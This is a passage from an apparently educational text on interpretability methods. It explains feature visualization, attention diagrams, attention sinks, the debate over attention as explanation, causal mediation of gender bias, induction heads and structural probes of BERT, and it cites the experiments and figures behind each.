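| None | close to 50% | 60% |

In the second task, synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The mixed and blurred images also gave 66% to 67%. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, which requires no knowledge of the channel, gave 63%. The two first authors, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

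This result is evidence against a large advantage for synthesised images, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Even the blurred photographs, which showed where the important patch was, hardly raised accuracy above 60%, so the task may have been too hard for any reference images to help much. Accuracy also differed greatly between channels. People could easily see the pattern for one channel that apparently responded to yellow and black, but for others neither kind of image made it clear. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover whatever excites a channel.

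### Do synthetic and natural images take the same path?

The experiments with people depend partly on how well people interpret pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested the images without human judges. If a synthesised image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat does as it passes through the network.

They used images synthesised for units in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. For each earlier layer, they measured the similarity between the activations for two images with *Spearman correlation*, which compares the order of the values from smallest to largest. They then placed the similarity between synthesised images and photographs of the same class on a scale:

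$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that, in the layer's activations, the synthesised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other. A score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. For example, if two photographs of cats had a similarity of 0.30, a cat and an aeroplane 0.20, and a real and a synthesised cat 0.21, the score would be 0.1.

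The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, where a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed flower or pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes and ten synthesised images for each, because comparing every photograph in the test set would have taken about 1,800 years of computation.

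Synthesised images look unlike anything in the training data, but ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. The researchers measured how similar the activations were for photographs from two other collections, one of which contained none of the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, these unfamiliar photographs had much more similar activations within a class than real and synthesised images did.

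It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the layout of the images. The comparison treats a channel's activations at different positions as separate values. Photographs usually show one animal near the middle, while a synthesised image may contain many eyes and snouts scattered across the frame. Such an image could get a low score because it activates the right channels in the wrong places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much this matters.

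The result also applies to images of whole classes, not to those for units in earlier layers. It doesn't undermine the evidence for curve detectors, where drawings and photographs confirmed what the synthesised images showed. A high score also wouldn't prove that an image is a reliable guide to what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, whose synthesised image shows realistic cows standing on grass. The network may process this image much like a photograph, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows.

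A network's owner can make synthesised images misleading while barely changing the network's ordinary behaviour, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on these images.

### A maximum says little about the rest of a function

At best, activation maximization finds the input where a function is highest, and minimization finds the input where it is lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved that these two inputs and the function's values at them do not determine its values at other inputs, even if the function is a neural network.

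Consider two functions of a single input between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x-1) \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x)$$

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at $x=0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x=1$. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any prediction of the value there based only on the two extremes will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. Each function has a flat stretch, so the extremes aren't unique, but tilting these stretches slightly would make them unique and hardly change the gap between the functions. A small network of the kind in the first section can compute either function.

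A prediction halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other way of using these extremes guarantees a smaller error for all neural networks. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a given input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Assuming that the function is simple helps little. The two extremes fully determine a linear function of one input, but not one of two inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

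The theorem can be criticised for requiring a guarantee that covers every possible function. Photographs that excite a unit cannot meet this standard either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, and neither can any other finite set of measurements if the function can take any values between them. Scientists still learn from finite measurements because the things they study are not arbitrary. Training may rarely produce units whose extremes are as misleading as those of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

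Geirhos and colleagues agree that theirs is a worst-case analysis. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce, but nobody knows how often it does. The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the first experiment with people, because an observer can still be right about particular units. It does imply that a high activation alone is not enough reason to trust a synthesised image. The reliability of such images for trained networks has to be tested by experiment, and the experimental results are far better for curve detectors than for whole classes.

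The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units whose interpretability had already been tested with people in a similar prediction task. They started the climb from photographs that excited each unit and measured how sharply its direction turned from one step to the next. Units with straighter paths at the start tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). The correlation was weaker over the whole climb, and a second measure of straightness showed no relation to interpretability, so the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

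### Newer methods and uses

Some later methods try to keep synthesised images closer to photographs. In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced *magnitude-constrained optimisation*, or MACO. It describes an image by the strength of each wave, $r$, and by its *phase*, $\varphi$, which sets where the wave's peaks lie:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. The algorithm keeps the strengths fixed and changes only the phases, so it cannot build up fine noise by making the fine waves stronger. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to draw the units that contribute to a network's decision, and describes the results as staying within the distribution of natural images. That claim is too strong, because the constraint rules out one kind of unnatural image and leaves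 many others. For example, an image with the wave strengths of a photograph and random phases looks like a cloudy texture. Geirhos and colleagues recommend their test for every new method, and here it would show whether the network processes these images more like photographs.

Researchers also use feature visualization to check directions found by other means. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images whose activations point as closely as possible along a *concept activation vector*, a direction that separates images containing a concept from other images. For concepts such as cars, cats and pool tables, the images showed exaggerated features of the concept, but were sometimes hard to interpret. This is some evidence that the directions represent their concepts, but the viewer knows which concept to look for. In a stricter test, people would match unlabelled images to concepts.

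*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) addresses a different doubt, that the patterns might come from the architecture or the synthesis method rather than what the network learned. It shows images for randomly chosen neurons in several vision transformers, alongside images for a transformer with random weights. This is the kind of control *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, although the comparison is by eye. Choosing neurons at random also prevents the researchers from showing only the most attractive results.

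Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful, but recommend it for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the technique to models that predict activity in the human brain. It synthesises images for single *voxels*, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scan measures. Earlier research had established that some brain regions respond to faces and others to scenes, so the researchers could check the images for voxels in those regions. The images for face regions contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene regions contained buildings, streets and receding ground. Images for a patch outside the standard regions resembled upright bodies, which the researchers treat as preliminary evidence that the patch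 responds to bodies. Scanning people while they look at photographs of bodies and other objects would test this directly.

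## Attention diagrams and what the lines mean

An attention diagram draws lines between the words of a text to show how a transformer moves information from one position to another. Each line's thickness shows a number that the model computed for that text. A thick line can carry almost no information, and the rest of the network may ignore what it does carry, so it is easy to read too much into one. For example, a thick line from "She" to "nurse" doesn't prove that the model worked out whom the pronoun refers to.

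### How a head computes its weights

An attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which work side by side with separate trained matrices. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model in Transformer Explainer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. At every position $j$, a head turns the residual stream into three vectors, a *query* $q_j$, a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are what the head moves:

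$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. To keep the formula short, $v_j$ includes the last matrix a head applies before adding its output to the residual stream. The weights that each position gives are positive and sum to 1.

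Suppose $d = 4$, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and three tokens have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A diagram would show these weights as a thick line, a thinner line and a faint line.

### BertViz and AttentionViz

The best-known tool for drawing these lines is BertViz. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) applies it to GPT-2 and to BERT, a Google model that uses the words on both sides of a position. BertViz's *head view* prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it gives weight to. One GPT-2 head links every word to the word before it, and others link the items of a list or the parts of an acronym.

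The *model view* shows a thumbnail of every head in a grid, with one row per layer, so users can pick out heads by the shape of their pattern. The *neuron view* shows how the individual coordinates of a query and the keys contribute to the attention weights. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decreased with distance. The queries were almost the same for every word, so the content of the text hardly mattered, and a few coordinates seemed to produce the decrease. Vig suggested editing those coordinates to change how far back the head attends, which would also have tested the explanation.

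BertViz shows one text at a time, so a pattern may be peculiar to that text. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead drew one map per head, each showing about 10,000 queries and keys from 200 sentences. They wanted each query to lie near the keys it gives weight to, but queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which makes them hard to compare.

They solved this by shifting all of a head's keys by the same vector $u$, which leaves the attention weights unchanged:

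$$q\cdot(k_j+u) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot u$$

The extra term $q \cdot u$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the formula for the weights, just as an added constant cancels in t-SNE. If we add (2, 0, 0, 0) to each key in the example above, the dot products become 6, 4 and 2, and the weights are still 67%, 24% and 9%. Yeh and colleagues choose the shift that gives queries and keys the same average. They also multiply the queries by a constant and divide the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged.

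After these adjustments, distance and dot product had an average rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, so closer query-key pairs generally had larger dot products. These correlations are for the vectors before t-SNE, UMAP or PCA reduces their dimensions. The map also mixes sentences, so a query may appear beside a key from another sentence, although no information passes between them.

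In the maps of a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image like words, one head grouped grey patches by brightness and another grouped coloured patches by hue. Several BERT heads produced spirals of tokens ordered by their position in the sentence, and the lines for single sentences showed that each token gave weight to the next one. In another head of the vision transformer, each patch gave weight only to itself. Yeh and colleagues checked this last finding against the model's weights and found that the head's query and key matrices were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the map.

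Four experts gave feedback on the finished tool. They liked being able to compare all the heads at once, but one distrusted t-SNE and UMAP and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Others wanted to know how much of the spirals came from word position alone, and suggested removing position information from the model to find out. Two proposed adapting the tool for causal tracing, and Yeh and colleagues left hypothesis testing to future work. The tool also showed that queries and keys in many GPT-2 heads had very different lengths, which none of the experts could explain. A later paper by other researchers linked uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths to unstable training.

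### Attention sinks

All four experts were surprised that many GPT-2 heads gave most of their weight to the first token, whatever it was. Vig and Belinkov had measured this on sentences from Wikipedia in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). On average, 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and in some heads over 97% did. Researchers now call such a token an *attention sink*.

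A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it cannot give zero weight to every token when the text contains nothing relevant to it. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, an earlier paper on BertViz, Vig (2019) interpreted weight on the first token as a "null pattern" for such cases. Vig suggested giving models a dedicated empty position to receive this weight, which would at least make the diagrams easier to read.

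For a sink to work this way, a large weight has to move very little information. This is possible because a head sums the products $\alpha_{ij}v_j$, so a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector $v_j$. The diagram shows only $\alpha_{ij}$. Suppose the value vectors in the example above have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 3. The three tokens then contribute vectors of length 0.07, 0.49 and 0.27, so the token with two thirds of the weight contributes the least.

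In BERT, a marker that separates two passages receives much of the attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. This helps explain why Clark and colleagues could change the weights on the marker with hardly any effect on BERT's predictions. Commas, full stops and very common words also had short vectors. In a system translating German into English, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

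A vector's length is a better guide than its attention weight, but two long vectors can cancel each other out, and later layers may not use their sum. Hiding the attention sink from a diagram can also make a head that is doing almost nothing appear to attend strongly to one word. AttentionViz, for example, can hide the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. If a head gives 97% of its weight to the first token and 2% to another word, that word's share becomes 67%.

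### Do the weights explain a prediction?

The dispute about attention as explanation began with older networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

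Researchers often coloured each word of a text by its attention weight $\alpha_t$ and presented the result as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that this is justified only if the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and different weights lead to different predictions. If different weights led to the same prediction, they would explain it equally well.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights agree with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output for that word and the change in the output when the word is deleted. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was only about 0.37 for an LSTM, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suggested that the correlation was lower for the LSTM because its vector for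 one word also contains information about the others. If so, a large weight at a word such as "waste" also falls on information about other words in the review.

To test the second premise, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often saw little change in the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive in both cases. The main exception was finding diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights often altered positive predictions, probably because a few words were enough to identify the disease.

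Such substitutes are easy to find because the output depends on $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t = \theta\cdot h_t$ is a score for each word, and different weights can produce the same sum. If three words have scores of −3, −5 and −4, then splitting the weight equally between the first two gives −4, and so does putting it all on the third. Both give a probability of 1.8%. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so it allows far more substitutions.

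In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence on the first premise but objected to the second experiment because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that only one explanation can be right. They then ran four tests of their own.

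First, they gave every word the same attention weight. This made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks, so those tasks are unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Second, they retrained the models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

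Third, they trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. The second model did this, though its weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text. On IMDb, the two models' weights differed by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69, yet the second model's F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the first.

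Finally, they gave fixed weights from various sources to a simple network that could not combine information from neighbouring words, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
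| The second model, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter, and on three of the four tasks the second model's weights are much worse indicators of this. But this result, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the LSTM's prediction depended on the information, and the second model made nearly the same predictions without it.

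Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the model reached its answer. Their results support using attention to highlight words that are probably relevant, but their second model strengthens Jain and Wallace's warning against treating attention as a faithful explanation.

The argument has continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject the formal arguments against attention weights and isolate a part of the weights, "efficient attention", which they find has a causal role in predictions. For a transformer with 144 heads, though, testing the particular head shown in a diagram is more useful than drawing a single conclusion about attention in general.

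### From a picture of bias to a causal test

Vig had made one such picture with BertViz. GPT-2 small continued the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if "She" were the nurse. When the last word was "He", it continued as if "He" were the doctor. Vig found that head 10 in layer 5 (counting from zero) had a thick line from "She" to "nurse", and a thicker line from "He" to "doctor" than to "nurse". Vig suggested that the model might encode gender bias and that this head could be a source of it.

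A year later, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues tested all 144 heads in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). *Causal mediation analysis* separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug therefore has an *indirect effect* through the aspirin (the *mediator*) and a *direct effect* that doesn't depend on it. In a language model, the cause is a change to the text and the mediator can be an attention head. The method is easier to apply to a model than to a patient, because researchers can run the model on the same sentence under every combination of conditions.

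One of the test sentences was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. Vig and colleagues divided the probability of the second continuation by that of the first to get a ratio $y$, and then replaced "she" with "he". If $y(w, a)$ is the ratio when the sentence contains the pronoun $w$ and the head uses the attention weights it would have for the pronoun $a$, the effects are:

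$$\text{total} = \frac{y(\text{he},\text{he})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1 \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{he},\text{she})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1 \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{she},\text{he})}{y(\text{she},\text{she})}-1$$

Activation patching measures the indirect effect, with the head's attention weights as the patch. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 0.50 for "she" and 0.70 for "he", which is 40% higher, so the total effect is 0.4. If the ratio is 0.55 when the sentence contains "she" but the head uses its weights for "he", the indirect effect is 0.1. If it is 0.65 when the sentence contains "he" but the head uses its weights for "she", the direct effect is 0.3. The two effects needn't add up to the total in a neural network, but they approximately did in GPT-2.

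Changing 10 heads together had as large an effect as changing all 144. The first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. A network with random weights showed no such concentration. The head in Vig's picture was among the three with the largest indirect effects. In the example Vig and colleagues show, it again linked the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate. Of the other two heads, one gave weight to the words just after that candidate and the other to the rival candidate.

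So the visual guess was right about this head, at least for sentences of this kind. Other heads matter too, even though 10 heads chosen for their strength can match the total effect of all 144. Many of the others reduced the effect, so the total includes influences that partly cancel. The main results also leave out sentences in which swapping the pronoun had a small effect or the opposite of the expected one, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small.

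Gender information also reaches the output by other routes. In "The nurse said that", replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. For sentences like this, Vig and colleagues measured the effects of individual neurons instead of attention heads. Attention diagrams don't show these effects, which were strongest in the word embeddings and the first layer.

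### Induction heads

The strongest case for reading attention diagrams comes from repeated text. When a word appears for the second time, the diagrams for some attention heads show a thick line from it to the word that followed it the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, defines these *induction heads* by two properties, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised. *Prefix matching* means the head gives weight to the token that came next last time, and *copying* means it raises that token's score as a prediction.

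In small models, an induction head works together with a second head in an earlier layer. Take the sequence "cup, seven, green, cup":

1. At every position, the earlier head copies information about the previous token. The vector at "seven" now records that "cup" came before it.
2. At the second "cup", the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding "cup". The key at "seven" fits, so "seven" gets most of the weight.
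3. The head's value vector raises the score of "seven" as the next token.

A model with one attention layer can't do this, because no earlier layer has moved information about the previous token into the keys. The lines alone do not establish the mechanism, though. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently. In those cases, an earlier head finds the first "cup" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

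Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Across 34 models, this difference typically rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

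At the same time, the path of training on a PCA plot turned sharply, which would be weak evidence by itself, since random walks also produce bends. The models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, just as the hypothesis implies, because the first two instances of "Mrs" there are followed by "Dursley".

Two developments that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

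$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the value of $s$, which lies between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer information that normally has to come from an earlier head. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence that those heads were responsible for it.

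The case is weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They performed no ablations on their largest models and had only about 15 training snapshots of each. The abrupt change might be when models learn to combine layers in general, which would let other mechanisms form at the same time. They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head and did more than copy, including one that linked words to their translations. These examples show that induction heads can do more abstract work, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

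*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds some of the missing ablations. Removing 1% of the induction heads substantially reduced the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Blocking only the induction pattern in selected heads lowered performance about as much as removing those heads. This second experiment changes the attention weights that the lines represent, and its result suggests that these heads work mainly through the pattern visible in the diagram.

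More recent work disagrees about how far the pattern alone can identify these heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on prefix matching and ignores copying, because earlier research found that nearly all heads copy to some extent. But *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found prefix matching, though weaker, even in models whose training did not directly reward copying from context and in which the usual abrupt change never appeared. The researchers also patched the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded were among the top five for prefix matching in the fully trained model. Some of the pattern may therefore come from a head's random initial weights, so researchers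 still need to ablate a head that shows the pattern before concluding that the model uses that head to copy.

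## Word senses and grammar in the geometry of BERT

Attention mixes information from the rest of a text into each word's vector. The embedding table holds a single vector for "bark", but after a few layers BERT has different vectors for the bark of a dog and the bark of a tree. Researchers call these vectors *contextual embeddings*. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token at each of its 12 layers. BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

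In 2019, researchers at Stanford and Google found that distances between BERT's vectors reflect both grammar and meaning. In later experiments, researchers changed the vectors and observed the output. They found that BERT relies on some, but not all, of this information.

### Parse trees as distances

Linguists often describe a sentence's grammar with a *parse tree*, which links each word to the word it depends on. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The tree connects "was" with "chef", even though "the store was out of food" appears in a row. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

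Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in BERT. Their *structural probe* is a matrix $B$ that they applied to the difference between two words' vectors:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

They trained $B$ on parsed newspaper sentences to make this squared distance match the tree distance. For each new sentence, they connected the words into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted how many of its links were correct.

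For layer 15 of BERT-large, the probe got 82.5% of the links right. Linking every word to its neighbour gets 48.9% right. Hewitt and Manning also tried the probe on a recurrent network with random weights, which combined ordinary word embeddings. The probe got 59.8% right there, so BERT's training accounts for much of the result. A matrix $B$ that reduced the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions did about as well as a full-sized one.

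The score also depends on the design of the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the probe with a more traditional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, although the probe did better on another measure. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes tend to link words that are close together in the sentence and do poorly on deeply nested structures. The probes were still far more accurate than a baseline that used only word order.

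### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning got better results with squared distances than with plain ones, and asked why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

In the tree for the sentence "She gave him books", "gave" is linked to each of the other three words, so those three are two links apart from one another. If straight-line distances had to equal tree distances, "she" and "him" would each be 1 from "gave" and 2 from each other, which would put "gave" halfway between them. For the same reason, "gave" would have to be halfway between "she" and "books". "Him" and "books" would then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

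Squared distances avoid the problem. Coenen and colleagues proved that any tree with $n$ words fits into $n-1$ dimensions so that the squared distance between any two words equals their tree distance. To construct such an arrangement, put the root of the tree at the origin and place every other word one unit from the word it depends on, along an axis of its own:

$$\text{gave}=(0,0,0) \quad \text{she}=(1,0,0) \quad \text{him}=(0,1,0) \quad \text{books}=(0,0,1)$$

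The squared distance between "she" and "him" is $1^2+1^2=2$, as required. If she gave him *old* books, "old" would depend on "books" and need a fourth axis, which would put it at (0, 0, 1, 1), at a squared distance of 3 from "she". In general, a path of $m$ links consists of $m$ unit steps at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is $m$.

A network wouldn't need to reserve an axis for each word. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so adding a random unit vector at each link gives almost the same distances. This makes squared distance a natural choice for the probe, but the evidence that BERT stores trees is that one matrix $B$ works on sentences that weren't used to train it. Finding a suitable $B$ for a single sentence wouldn't be enough, because one almost always exists. A matrix can move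 a few dozen vectors in 1,024 dimensions to nearly any positions.

Coenen and colleagues drew the transformed vectors with PCA and added the links of the parse tree. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation, whereas an exact match to the tree would give 1. They suggest that BERT represents something beyond the parse tree. The probe's bias toward nearby words might also explain some of the variation, since some relations join neighbouring words more often than others.

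They also looked for grammar in the attention weights. For each pair of words, they collected the weights from all 144 heads of BERT-base and trained linear classifiers on them. One classifier distinguished grammatically linked pairs from unlinked ones with 85.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Another identified which of 30 relations joined two linked words with 71.9% accuracy, where always naming the most common relation gives about 12%. The second classifier recognised 95% of the links to words such as "the", but only 8% of those to adverbial clauses.

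Some of this success may come from the distance between words rather than from grammar. Several BERT heads attend to the next word whatever it is, so the weights also contain information about how far apart two words are, and linked words are often neighbours. A classifier given only the distance between the words would have been a useful comparison.

### From a map of "die" to a measurement

To study meaning, Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool. The user types a word, and the tool finds 1,000 sentences containing it in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. It runs them through BERT-base and uses UMAP to plot the word's vector from each sentence. For "die", the plot showed three well-separated clusters with different meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences were ordered roughly by how many people had died.

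UMAP can make clusters look more separate than they are, and the team later tested the pattern without it. Two of its members, Wattenberg and Viégas, had already warned against misreading t-SNE maps. All the sentences also came from one source, which may matter because some BERT neurons seem to change meaning between data sets, as the next section describes.

They averaged the full vectors for each sense of each word in a labelled collection of texts to get a *centroid* for that sense. They then assigned each word in a separate test set to the sense with the nearest centroid, or to its most common sense if the word was missing from the labelled collection. This method had an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. A similar method applied to ELMo, an older recurrent model, had scored 70.1.

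The distances therefore contain information about meaning, but the map of "die" makes the senses look more clearly separated than they usually are. The classifier got more than a quarter of cases wrong, presumably because many dictionary senses are much closer to each other than those of "die".

Coenen and colleagues then asked whether BERT keeps word senses in a particular subspace. They trained a matrix to bring vectors with the same sense closer together and push different senses apart, and repeated the classification with the transformed vectors. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size:

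| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

A random projection to 128 dimensions does nearly as well as a trained one, because random matrices roughly preserve the distances between points. The trained column alone therefore doesn't show that BERT stores meaning in about 128 dimensions. At full size, training adds only half a point. The gap grows to 4.3 points at 16 dimensions, so some directions carry more information about word senses than others. This is a much weaker finding than BERT having a separate subspace for meaning.

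They also conjectured that BERT represents meaning and grammar in separate subspaces, because their matrix and the one from Hewitt and Manning seemed to pick out perpendicular directions. But small random subspaces are also nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the conjecture needs the same kind of control.

In their last experiment, they took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". They then divided the word's similarity to the centroid of its own sense by its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 for separate sentences to 1.28 for joined ones. The share of words closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio, so the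 extra length wasn't responsible.

This shows that a conflicting context can pull a word's vector towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT absorbs meaning from neighbouring words indiscriminately. But they did not check whether this made its predictions worse, and neither 2019 paper tested whether BERT uses these distances.

### Editing the grammar

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The blank can hold "was" or "were", depending on whether the boy is falling too. They used gradient descent to change BERT's vectors until a probe recovered the parse tree they had chosen, then ran the rest of BERT on the changed vectors.

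Editing the vectors towards the plural tree made plural verbs more likely, with significant effects in layers 6 to 14, among others. The edits worked best with a more flexible, three-layer distance probe. Edits made with probes for a word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model further trained to answer questions. Probes recovered trees from it accurately, but changing the trees had little consistent effect on its answers, so the model may not use this information.

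Gradient descent can change more than the intended property. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a more restricted edit. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb must agree with "skater", because "the officers love" is a relative clause. The researchers found eight directions that distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them, and moved the vector at the blank to the "inside" side.

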